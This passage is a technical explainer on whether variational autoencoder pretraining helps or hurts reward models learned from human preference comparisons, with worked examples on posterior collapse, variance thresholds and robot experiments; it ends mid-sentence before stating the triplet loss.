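# Variational autoencoder pretraining before preference learning: when reconstruction helps or hurts a learned reward

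## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what its representation is

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what a person wants when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. The person looks at pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviours in a way that agrees with those picks, and a robot or game-playing program then learns to act so that its score is high. Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, whereas recordings of behaviour that nobody has judged cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to try training the network on the recordings first. One way to do this is with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a short, noisy vector and learns to rebuild the input from it. Between 2020 and 2025 several groups tried this, mostly with simulated robots and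 Atari games, and found that rebuilding the input made some learned rewards better and others worse.

Reward learning from comparisons took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. Their motivating examples were robots cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, tasks where most people can recognise a good performance but few could define one in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The simulated-robot runs with a human rater used 700 such choices. Some earlier systems had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues instead used a deep network that had to learn both which features to use and how much each one matters from the same few hundred choices.

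### From answers to a score

A trajectory is a sequence of states that records one piece of behaviour, and a preference query asks which of two trajectories a person prefers. Let $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ be the scores that the reward model gives to trajectories A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the person picks A:

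$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because only the difference enters the formula, so a learned reward has no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

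*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes one justification for the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. The survey also describes a "rationality coefficient" $\beta$ that multiplies the scores. With $\beta = 3$, the same pair of scores gives 0.95 instead of 0.73, which describes a more reliable judge. Comparisons alone cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, because a reliable judge with small reward differences and a less reliable judge with large ones produce the same answers.

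Training adjusts the network to make the answers it has collected as probable as possible. With $\ell = 1$ when the person chose A and $\ell = 0$ when the person chose B, the cross-entropy loss for one query is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\,\ell \log P(A \succ B) - (1 - \ell) \log P(B \succ A)$$

In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person picks A and $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the person picks B. The correction is larger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability. If the person picked A, the gradient update pushes $R(A)$ up and $R(B)$ down with strength $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$. If the gap between the scores had been 5 instead of 1, the strength would have been under 0.01. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently barely change it, so a model that has found a shortcut to the right answers gets very little training signal to learn anything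 else.

Implementations differ in what $R$ scores. Christiano and colleagues score every moment and sum the scores over a short clip. They also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Other methods score a whole trajectory at once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories and notes that this makes it harder to work out which moment earned the preference. It also cites a finding by Knox and others (2022) that people's choices between clips follow regret (how far the behaviour falls short of the best available) more closely than they follow summed reward. If so, the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards is somewhat wrong about real people. A good deal of the evidence on VAE pretraining comes from simulated judges, which can't reveal this problem because they are programmed to pick the clip with the higher true reward.

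### The encoder and what sits on top of it

It helps to cut the reward model in two. The encoder $\phi$ turns the raw trajectory $\xi$ into a short vector, the embedding. The reward layer turns the embedding into a score:

$$R(\xi) = R_\theta(\phi(\xi))$$

"Representation" in this literature usually means the embedding, or the function that produces it.

The encoder has far more weights than the reward computed from its output. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learns embeddings from people's judgements of which behaviours are alike. In its task with a simulated robot arm at a table, each trajectory has 21 steps of 97 numbers, or 2,037 numbers in all. The encoder passes these through two layers of 1,024 units and outputs six numbers, which takes about 3.1 million weights. A reward that is a weighted sum of the six outputs needs only six more (a constant term would cancel, since only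 differences count). Each preference answer carries at most one bit, so two hundred answers are plenty to determine the six reward weights but far too few to determine the encoder's three million.

The counting argument is not enough by itself, because large networks often generalise well from fewer examples than they have weights. The main difficulty is that many different encoders fit the same answers equally well. When two properties of the behaviour rise and fall together in the training data, the answers cannot be used to tell them apart. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the reward in the training data but does not cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) repeats the standard example, which comes from reinforcement learning proper. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lies to the right, and agents end up running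 right instead of getting the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, deliberately produced the same kind of failure in learned rewards. In one task, a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and the true reward depends on how close the spoon is to the mouth. Nearly all recorded trajectories approach from the front. On those recordings, the signed difference between spoon and mouth works about as well as the absolute distance, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference. A robot that maximises this reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the signed difference is even smaller. The model was trained on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward, so a shortage of labels is only part of the explanation, and more labels on the same kind of recordings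 would probably not have fixed the problem.

In the same experiments, removing inputs improved performance on one task, and adding a feature improved it on another. In a reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and angular velocities. Performance rose, and it fell almost linearly with the number of these distractors they left in. This is a problem for any method that tries to preserve everything in the input. In an itch-scratching task, the model had all the low-level information it needed but still failed, even with more data and bigger networks. Performance jumped when the experimenters gave it a ready-made feature indicating whether a proper scratch had just happened. The right feature can therefore help more than a large amount of additional preference data, which is the reason to work on the encoder separately.

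### Choices that differ between experiments

The simplest way to use unjudged recordings is pretraining: train the encoder on one loss, such as the VAE's, and afterwards train it, or layers on top of it, on another. The alternative is an auxiliary loss, which joins the main one during the same training,

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much the extra term counts. The two are easy to lump together, and Kaufmann and colleagues rightly list them under separate headings. After pretraining, the early loss has no further say. Preference training can undo whatever it did, at least if the encoder is still free to move. An auxiliary loss keeps pulling to the end, so the encoder settles on a compromise between predicting the answers and, say, rebuilding the input.

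The encoder can be either frozen while the reward is learned or trained further. Freezing protects a good embedding from a handful of unrepresentative answers, but it also makes a bad embedding permanent because information the encoder discarded cannot be recovered. Further training can repair a bad embedding, but it also makes it possible again for the encoder to learn spurious features.

The reward layer can be linear (a weighted sum of the embedding's entries) or a small neural network, though "small" is relative. In the SIRL experiments with the robot arm, Bobu and colleagues put new layers of 1,024 units on top of a six-number embedding, and these layers alone had around a million weights.

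The choice between linear and neural matters more than it might seem, because an embedding can contain everything a reward needs and still be useless to a linear one. Take a robot that carries a cup past a laptop, and an embedding with two entries: the distance $d$ from the laptop, and the tilt $a$ of the cup, which is $-1$ when the cup lies on its left side, 0 when it stands upright and $+1$ when it lies on its right side. The person wants the cup upright and far from the laptop:

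$$R = d - 2|a|$$

The embedding contains both facts without loss, but a linear reward $w_1 d + w_2 a$ cannot fit the person's preferences about tilt. At equal distances, the person prefers upright to right-tilted, which requires $w_2 < 0$, and upright to left-tilted, which requires $w_2 > 0$. No value of $w_2$ satisfies both. With a balanced set of answers, the best compromise is $w_2 = 0$, which ignores tilt and gives each of these comparisons a probability of one half.

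There are two ways to fix this. A neural reward layer can compute $|a|$ from $a$ with just two hidden units, since $|a| = \max(0, a) + \max(0, -a)$. Alternatively, a better encoder can output $|a|$ instead of $a$, and a linear reward layer can then represent the reward exactly. SIRL includes a similar test case in GridRobot, the simpler of its two simulated worlds, where the robot's raw input includes an angle between $-90°$ and $90°$ and the simulated person cares about its absolute value.

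If every cup in the recordings tilts to the right, the example becomes like the spoon case. Then $w_2 = -2$ fits all the answers, and the reward gives a left-tilted cup a bonus of 2 over an upright one. A neural layer would not necessarily prevent this, because none of the answers involve a left-tilted cup. The reward model of Tien and colleagues went wrong even though it was a neural network with two hidden layers.

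### What a good representation should do

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 100 robotics papers and sets out four requirements. Their common names, completeness, simplicity, minimality and explainability, come from a later user study of robot signals, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025).

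Completeness means that the embedding captures everything relevant to the task, so that the person's true reward is expressible on top of it. Simplicity means that one can get at this content with little human effort, which in practice means with a linear map. Minimality means leaving out what is irrelevant. Explainability means that people can inspect and understand the embedding. The survey by Bobu and colleagues packs the first three into one formula. With $\phi_H$ for the features that the human uses and $\phi_R$ for the robot's embedding, the alignment between them is

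$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum \left\| F^{\top} \phi_R - \phi_H \right\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over possible sequences of states. $F$ is the best linear map from the robot's embedding to the human's features, and the last term penalizes every entry in the embedding. The cup embedding with $d$ and $a$ is complete and small but not simple, which lowers its $\psi$ score.

The length penalty is the weakest part of the formula. Bobu and colleagues want to exclude irrelevant content, but they penalize the number of entries, and a six-entry embedding can hold six spurious features. Dennler and colleagues define minimality as the ability of a representation to exist in few dimensions, which is easier to measure but further from that aim. The difference between a short embedding and a relevant one matters particularly for VAEs, since their embeddings are short by design.

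### How experiments keep score

Feature prediction error is the most direct measure of an embedding. In the SIRL experiments, researchers froze the embedding, fitted a linear map from it to the task's true features on 80% of a set of trajectories, and recorded the mean squared error on the remaining 20%. This error resembles the first term of $\psi$, so it reflects both completeness and simplicity. For the cup embedding, if the three tilts are equally common and unrelated to distance, the best linear map predicts the average of $|a|$, 2/3, every time. Its error on that feature is 2/9, or about 0.22, although the embedding determines $|a|$ exactly. A high error can therefore mean either that the embedding lacks the information or that it holds the information in a form a linear map can't recover. The measure also requires the true features, which experimenters know only when they have defined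 them.

Test preference accuracy is the share of unseen preference queries for which the learned reward predicts the person's answer. Guessing gives 50%. In SIRL's simulations, Bobu and colleagues averaged it for each embedding over 20 randomly chosen reward functions, so that an embedding could not score well by suiting only one person's preferences. Dennler and colleagues use the same measure, with a neural reward layer, as their test of completeness. It is easy to compute and requires no knowledge of the true features. Its weakness is that the unseen queries normally come from the same pool of behaviour as the training queries, so they share any spurious patterns.

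For linear rewards there is a measure of whether the weights themselves are right. Dennler and colleagues compute the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the estimated ones,

$$\frac{\omega_{\text{true}} \cdot \omega_{\text{est}}}{\|\omega_{\text{true}}\| \, \|\omega_{\text{est}}\|}$$

and average it over many weight vectors that are plausible given the answers so far. In the repaired cup embedding, with entries $d$ and $|a|$, the true weights are $(1, -2)$. An estimate of $(1, 0)$, which ignores tilt, scores 0.45, and an estimate of $(2, -4)$ scores a full 1, as it should, since doubling a reward changes nothing about which behaviour is better. They then take the area under the curve of this alignment over 100 comparisons, which favours embeddings that get the weights right early. With real people nobody knows the true weights, so the study substitutes the embedding of whichever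 behaviour the participant ranked first. That is a reasonable stand-in, but it means that the target itself changes from one embedding to the next, and the comparison between embeddings is less clean than it is for accuracy.

The last measure, and the one that people who build robots presumably care about, is the return of a policy. One trains a policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) on the learned reward, lets it act, and adds up the *true* reward it collects. Kaufmann and colleagues call this the rollout method and note that it is often out of the question in medicine or driving, where a bad policy does harm while one is measuring it. In simulation it is feasible, and it can contradict the accuracy figures flatly. These are the results of Tien and colleagues with 52,326 comparisons per task, averaged over three training runs:

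| Task | Test preference accuracy | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues found that the fault lay in the learned reward, not in the policy training. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy trained on it a higher score than it gave the successful one (277 against 124 in the feeding task). The reward was wrong, and following it led the policy into situations that the training data did not cover. Validation accuracy also did not rank the models reliably. In tests with noisy answers, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data.

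An experiment that reports only accuracy therefore does not show whether the reward would remain reliable when a policy is trained to maximise it. Accuracy is still useful for comparing embeddings, because a reward that fails on unseen queries from the same pool is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones. A clear loss of accuracy is always a bad sign, but a gain is weaker evidence of a better reward than it appears.

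The claim that pretraining helps is meaningful only relative to a particular baseline and number of labels. Both SIRL and the study by Dennler and colleagues include an untrained encoder with random weights, which has no spurious features to unlearn and is a harder baseline to beat than one might expect. An embedding pretrained on unlabeled recordings may beat a random one after 20 human answers but lose its lead after 1,000, once there are enough answers to train an unfrozen encoder on their own. Any human answers used to learn the embedding should also be counted. In the SIRL simulations, the methods that learn their embedding from people used between 100 and 1,000 answers for that alone, before the 10 to 190 preference queries used for each reward. A VAE needs no human answers for its embedding, so if it ties with one of these methods after the same number of preference queries, it has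 used fewer answers in total.

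## What a variational autoencoder keeps and what it discards

Pretraining a VAE uses no human answers, so the VAE gets no information about which properties of the behaviour a person cares about. The embedding's contents depend on the recordings, the units of their coordinates, and a few settings the experimenter picks. For the simplest kind of VAE, theorists have worked out exactly which properties the embedding keeps, and the rule involves only how much each property makes the input vary.

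### The loss, term by term

The VAE comes from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder takes an input $x$ (here a trajectory, flattened into one long list of numbers) and describes it by a small cloud of possible embeddings instead of a single point. For each of the $k$ entries of the embedding it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Training then draws the entry at random:

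$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. All the randomness sits in $\epsilon_j$, which does not depend on any network weight, so gradients can pass through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ back to the encoder. A second network, the decoder $f$, turns $z$ into a rebuilt copy $f(z)$ of the input. After pretraining, experimenters usually throw the decoder away and hand the means to the reward layer as the embedding.

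For real-valued inputs the loss is, up to a constant,

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \frac{1}{2s}\, \mathbb{E}\,\| x - f(z) \|^2 \;+\; \frac{b}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, averaged over the random draws. $s$ is the assumed variance of the noise around the decoder's output. A small $s$ increases the loss from each error, while a large $s$ reduces it by treating errors as noise. The squared error weights all coordinates equally, so an error of 0.1 in an elbow position adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.1 in the tilt of a cup, regardless of which matters more to the person.

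The second part is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) term, which measures how far the encoder's cloud is from a fixed standard normal distribution, called the prior. The $\mu_j^2$ pulls the means towards zero, and the other pieces pull the standard deviations towards 1. An entry with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ adds about 2.3 to the KL term, before the weight $b$ is applied. An entry with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every input adds nothing, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the trajectory. Kingma and Welling give the KL term a weight of one. Later variants, called β-VAEs, let the weight $b$ vary.

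The random draw makes the reconstruction and KL terms compete. If two trajectories have means 0.1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the decoder can hardly distinguish them. The encoder can separate them by moving the means apart or by shrinking the noise, but either change increases the KL term. Training therefore favors separating trajectories that would add a large reconstruction error if confused. That error is the squared distance between the trajectories as raw inputs, regardless of how much their rewards differ.

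### Which directions survive

Suppose that the encoder's means and the decoder's output are both linear functions, and that each coordinate of the data has an average of zero. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, found the best possible solution for this case. It treats the data one direction at a time, where a direction is a weighted combination of coordinates that vary together. A direction in which the data have variance $\lambda$ makes it into the embedding only if

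$$\lambda > b s$$

The KL weight and the decoder noise matter only through their product, so doubling either one raises the threshold by the same amount.

One can see where the threshold comes from by putting their solution back into the loss. Let $r = \lambda / (bs)$. If the VAE drops the direction, the KL cost is zero and the whole variance remains as reconstruction error. If it keeps the direction, the best choice leaves an expected squared error of exactly $bs$ and pays a KL cost that grows with the logarithm of $r$:

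$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{b}{2}\, r, \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{b}{2}\,(1 + \log r)$$

At $r = 1$, dropping the direction and keeping it give the same loss. At $r = 4$, dropping it gives a loss of 4 units and keeping it gives 2.4. Below $r = 1$, encoding the direction always raises the KL term by more than it lowers the reconstruction term.

The length of the embedding sets a second limit. An embedding with $k$ entries keeps at most $k$ directions, and Wang and Ziyin show that these are the ones with the largest variance. A short embedding drops the lower-variance directions and leaves the others intact, whereas a high threshold also shrinks the directions that remain, so the decoder rebuilds them at $1 - 1/r$ of their true size.

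This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique that finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most and ranks them by variance. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved the connection in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the VAE loss with its sign flipped). At the optimum of a linear VAE with $b = 1$ and a learned $s$, the columns of the decoder are the top $k$ principal components, each multiplied by a scale factor. A linear VAE is thus a noisy way of doing PCA, which selects directions by variance regardless of what the data will be used for.

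### A robot arm and a cup

A robot carrying a cup might be described by 63 coordinates. Sixty of them describe the arm, rise and fall together as it moves from side to side, and have a variance of 0.04 each. The other three describe the cup's tilt, also move together, and have a variance of 0.1 each. Arm position and tilt are unrelated. When coordinates move together, their variances add along the shared direction, so the arm direction has variance $60 \times 0.04 = 2.4$ and the tilt direction has variance $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. The arm direction has more variance because it combines twenty times as many coordinates, even though each one varies less than a tilt coordinate.

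With $b = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, the reconstruction loss is the plain sum of squared errors. The threshold is 0.5, so the VAE keeps the arm position and drops the tilt. Encoding half of the tilt's variance would reduce the reconstruction loss by 0.15 but increase the KL term by 0.35.

If the person wants the cup upright and has no view about the arm, a reward layer on top of the frozen encoder will do no better than guessing, however many human answers it is trained on. Yet the VAE reproduces 85% of the variation in the data, since decoding from the means leaves a squared error of about 0.10 for the arm and 0.30 for the tilt out of a total variance of 2.7. If the encoder is unfrozen, preference training can recover the tilt from the raw input, but this uses human answers that the pretraining was supposed to save.

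Fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the outcome:

| Change | Arm variance | Tilt variance | Threshold $bs$ | Entries | What the VAE keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | Arm |
| KL weight of 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | Both |
| Tilt values doubled by a change of units | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 | Both |
| Tilt values doubled, one entry | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Arm |
| Tilt values tripled, one entry | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1 | Tilt |
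| Every coordinate rescaled to variance 1, one entry | 60 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | Arm |

The person's preferences are the same in every row. Rescaling all coordinates to variance 1, a common precaution, lifts the tilt over the threshold here. But it also increases the arm's lead from a factor of 8 to a factor of 20, so it doesn't help when the embedding has too few dimensions to keep both.

Some programs average the squared error over the coordinates instead of summing it. With 63 coordinates, averaging is equivalent to setting $s = 31.5$. If $b$ stays at 1, the threshold is also 31.5, and the autoencoder discards both the arm and the tilt when the data are in their original units. Two experiments with the same reported KL weight can therefore have thresholds that differ by a factor of 63.

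### The argument for reconstruction

The argument for pretraining on reconstruction is short and, as far as it goes, correct. If the decoder can rebuild every trajectory exactly from its embedding, so that $f(\phi(\xi)) = \xi$, then for any reward at all

$$R(\xi) = R\big(f(\phi(\xi))\big)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the embedding, so the embedding must contain everything the person cares about, even if the experimenter doesn't know what that is. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees what the survey by Bobu and colleagues calls completeness.

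Reconstruction doesn't guarantee simplicity. If the reward is computed by first rebuilding the input, the reward layer has to do the decoder's work before it can evaluate the reward. When the reward depends on the size of the cup's tilt, $|a|$, an embedding that contains only $|a|$ would suit a linear layer. But reconstruction also requires the sign of $a$, which records which way the cup leans, so it works against the simplification that would make the reward easy to learn. Reconstruction doesn't guarantee minimality either. The distractors that hurt the reward models of Tien and colleagues, such as joint angles, are part of the input, so a VAE has to reconstruct them too.

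Completeness requires exact reconstruction, which a VAE never achieves. SIRL's embedding for the simulated arm, a task on which VAE pretraining did badly, has six entries for 2,037 input numbers. A VAE with nonlinear networks can pack more into six numbers than PCA can, since it can follow curved patterns in the data, but it still has to leave out whatever adds least to the reconstruction error. Making $s$ smaller does not remove this limit. Lucas and colleagues show that when a linear VAE learns $s$ itself, the best value is the average variance of the directions it has left out. In the cup example with one entry, that is 0.3 spread over 62 directions, or about 0.005. The tilt's variance is sixty times higher than this threshold, but the VAE still drops it because the only entry already encodes the arm.

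Redundant inputs make the allocation of entries more uneven. Robot recordings tend to describe one fact many times, since moving one joint shifts the position of everything beyond it. Repetition over time has the same effect. In a trajectory of 21 steps, an object whose position varies between recordings but not within them contributes to the variance 21 times, while a splash that lasts for one step contributes once. People often judge behaviour by brief events such as a spill or a collision, which a squared error summed over time weights least.

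### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder outputs the prior as the cloud for every input. (The posterior is the cloud, the distribution over embeddings given the input.) The embedding then carries no information, and the decoder can do no better than output the average trajectory. Collapse is complete if it affects every entry of the embedding and partial if it affects only some. In the linear case, collapse results from the variance threshold $bs$. It is partial when $bs$ exceeds the variance of some directions that the embedding had room for, and complete when $bs$ is at least the largest variance in the data.

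Lucas and colleagues traced collapse to the probabilistic model itself: if $s$ is large, the model explains variation in the data as noise. Researchers had previously attributed collapse mainly to the KL term or to decoders powerful enough to model the data without the embedding, but Lucas and colleagues found it even in linear VAEs, whose decoders are very weak. They then tested how far their explanation carries over to nonlinear networks. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they trained VAEs with 200-entry embeddings and counted an entry as collapsed if it contributed less than 0.01 to the KL term for at least 99% of the inputs. With $s$ fixed at 10, about 90% of the entries collapsed. The share fell to 27% at $s = 1$ (a value that many public implementations use), to 3% at 0.1 and to zero at 0.01. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the share did not fall steadily as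 $s$ decreased. It went from 81% to 3%, then rose to 33% before reaching zero.

The threshold formula also predicts fairly well when nonlinear VAEs collapse. For a nonlinear VAE on MNIST with $s = 1$, Wang and Ziyin calculated that the last direction should disappear at a KL weight of about 5.1, and they observed complete collapse at around 5. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived the condition for complete collapse without assuming linear networks. They tested it with a convolutional VAE on small greyscale pictures of clothing. The formula gave a critical KL weight of 22.15, and the KL term dropped to zero at about that weight. These tests mostly concern complete collapse. It is less certain how a nonlinear VAE ranks the directions above the threshold, and that ranking matters more for reward learning.

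*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) gives a different account, proving that collapse occurs exactly when the data cannot determine the value of the embedding. The same VAE may therefore collapse on one dataset and not on another.

Lucas and colleagues recommend learning $s$ together with the network weights as a remedy for collapse. Wang and Ziyin reply that this is not sufficient, because with $b = 1$ a linear VAE with a learned $s$ still collapses completely on some datasets. They advise a KL weight below 1 as well. Lucas and colleagues' own measurements on MNIST also suggest that learning $s$ is not always enough, since between 23% and 74% of the entries still collapsed, depending on the starting value of $s$.

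Not all of this is harmful. The MNIST model with the best final loss in those experiments had lost nearly half of its 200 entries, and Wang and Ziyin point out that partial collapse can filter out noise. For a reward model, the effect depends on what the lost directions contained. Discarding sensor jitter leaves the reward layer with fewer irrelevant inputs that could skew its output, but discarding the tilt of the cup leaves it unable to represent the reward. The loss is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires either the true features or some human answers.

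### Variance against relevance

Whether reconstruction helps therefore depends largely on whether the properties people care about account for much of the variance in the data. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested this for image classification and found that they mostly do not. They split the pixel data of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many categories, into directions ranked by variance, as PCA does. Then they trained one classifier on images that contained only the top directions, which account for 90% of the variance, and another on images that contained only the bottom directions, which account for about 20%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets overlap.) The images with the top directions look much more like the originals to a human eye, but the classifier trained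 on them reached 45% accuracy, compared with 55% for the one trained on the bottom directions.

They argue that the features useful for recognition lie mostly in the low-variance directions, and that the mismatch with reconstruction grows when images have backgrounds, finer categories or higher resolution. They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones far more slowly, so the useful features emerge late in training, well after the reconstructed images begin to look good. In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ten categories of photographs, one with the reconstruction loss alone and one with an added classification loss. The two could reach the same reconstruction error while their classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%, so a low reconstruction error can accompany either a good embedding or a poor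 one. With enough capacity, the added classification loss improved the embedding without worsening reconstruction.

Balestriero and LeCun report exceptions. For images without a background, the high-variance directions were also the useful ones, even with an embedding a fifth as long as the input. Hiding parts of the input and training the autoencoder to fill them in helped on the harder datasets, though the best size for the hidden patches varied by dataset. They also proved that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes no difference in the linear case, but the proof does not cover VAEs, which add noise to the embedding instead. Classifying photographs also differs considerably from judging robots. A list of joint positions has no photographic background, although sixty redundant arm coordinates can play much the same role. In a video game with a fixed backdrop, the backdrop has no variance,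 so a decoder can reproduce it without using the embedding.

In *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024) provide evidence in favour of reconstruction. They compare VAEs with contrastive methods, which don't reconstruct their input. A contrastive method makes several altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to copies of the same image and dissimilar embeddings to copies of different images. These embeddings have generally been better than those of VAEs for recognising objects. Bizeul and colleagues argue that contrastive methods do better because they discard style, meaning whatever differs between the altered copies of an image, such as an object's position or orientation. A later task may need that information, so they conclude that a general-purpose embedding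 should preserve as much about the data as possible.

SimVAE trains a VAE on groups of related images and replaces the single fixed distribution with one cluster for each group, so that related images are placed close together but the model still has to rebuild each one. It outperformed the contrastive methods on tasks that need style information, by 14.8% on CelebA. It matched or beat them at recognising content in simple image sets. It remained behind them on more complex sets, though it improved on earlier VAEs by 15% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

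Much of what people want a robot's reward to capture is style in this sense, such as how far the cup is from the laptop and whether the cup is upright. An encoder trained to ignore position and orientation would lose these details. However, SimVAE's advantage over ordinary VAEs comes from information about which images belong together, which a VAE pretrained on unlabelled behaviour doesn't have. The results support the view that reconstruction preserves information that contrastive methods may discard, but they give much less support to the idea that reconstruction alone will prioritise the right information. The comparison with contrastive methods is somewhat different in control tasks, where the alternatives also include predicting what happens next.

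### Variational methods that do not rebuild behaviour

Work on learned rewards also uses the same mathematics in two other ways. Both sample from an encoder and include a KL term, and some of their names sound like VAE pretraining, but neither has a decoder that reproduces the behaviour.

The first encodes people. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start from the problem that users disagree. If half of them want detailed answers from a chatbot and the other half want short ones, a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices will score the two kinds of answer about equally and suit nobody. In variational preference learning, the encoder reads a handful of labelled comparisons from one user and outputs a cloud of vectors $z$ that describes that user's taste. The reward model then scores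 a state with the help of this vector, as $R(s, z)$, where $s$ now stands for a state. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log P(\text{the user's answer} \mid s_A, s_B, z)\right] - \text{KL}$$

Poddar and colleagues' method replaces the reconstruction loss with the probability of the user's answers. It cannot use recordings that nobody has judged, and it requires data on which answers came from the same person. In their experiments with language models, they report that it predicted rewards 10–25% better than existing approaches. This is a good result for personalisation, but it doesn't show whether reconstructing trajectories produces a useful embedding of behaviour.

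The second use is the variational information bottleneck, which compresses the reward model's input and keeps only what helps to predict the answers. *InfoRM* (2024) brought it to reward models for language models. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), writes out the objective in full. With $x^w$ for the response that the person chose and $x^l$ for the one they rejected, it amounts to minimising

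$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + b \left[ \text{KL}(x^w) + \text{KL}(x^l) \right]$$

This is the VAE loss with the preference loss in place of the reconstruction loss. It still penalizes every bit the encoder passes on, but a bit can offset its penalty only by making the person's choice more predictable.

How much difference this makes can be seen from Wang and Ziyin's theorem, which also covers models that predict a target other than their own input. The quantity that has to clear the threshold is then the variance in the target that a direction of the input accounts for. If the target in the cup example is a reward that depends on tilt alone, the arm direction scores zero and disappears at any threshold, however many coordinates it has. The tilt survives as long as the variance of the reward exceeds $bs$. (The theorem assumes a numerical target, and comparisons are not quite that, but the logic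 is similar.)

A bottleneck thus selects features by how well they predict the answers, whereas a VAE selects them by variance. However, the bottleneck can't learn from unjudged recordings, because its loss requires answers to predict. It also keeps spurious features that predict the answers it was trained on, such as the signed difference in the spoon-feeding task.

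## The direct test: robot rewards with and without VAE pretraining

The linear theory describes what a VAE drops but doesn't estimate how much that harms a learned reward. The most direct measurement comes from the SIRL study, which Bobu and colleagues presented at a conference on human-robot interaction in March 2023. In two simulated robot worlds, they trained their reward-learning methods both from a VAE's encoder and from scratch. The study was mainly about a new kind of question to ask people. VAE pretraining helped only encoders that were then trained on the answers to that question, and it did not always help those.

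### Similarity queries and the triplet loss

Similarity-based implicit representation learning (SIRL) is based on the idea that people's preferences change more often than the features they care about. Someone may want a robot to carry a favourite mug low over the table in case it slips, but on another day want it held high, clear of a steaming meal. They may want a full mug kept away from the laptop and a nearly empty one close to it, to leave the rest of the table free. Height above the table and distance from the laptop matter in all of these cases, so an encoder that outputs those two features would be useful for all of the rewards.

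Bobu and colleagues teach the encoder such features with similarity queries, which show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. They use three because people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones. Asking whether two trajectories are similar would also have required each person to choose their own threshold for "similar".

The training loss uses the squared distance between embeddings, $d(\xi, \xi') = \|\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')\|^2$. With $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ for the pair that the person picked and $\xi_N$ for the odd one out, the loss for one query is

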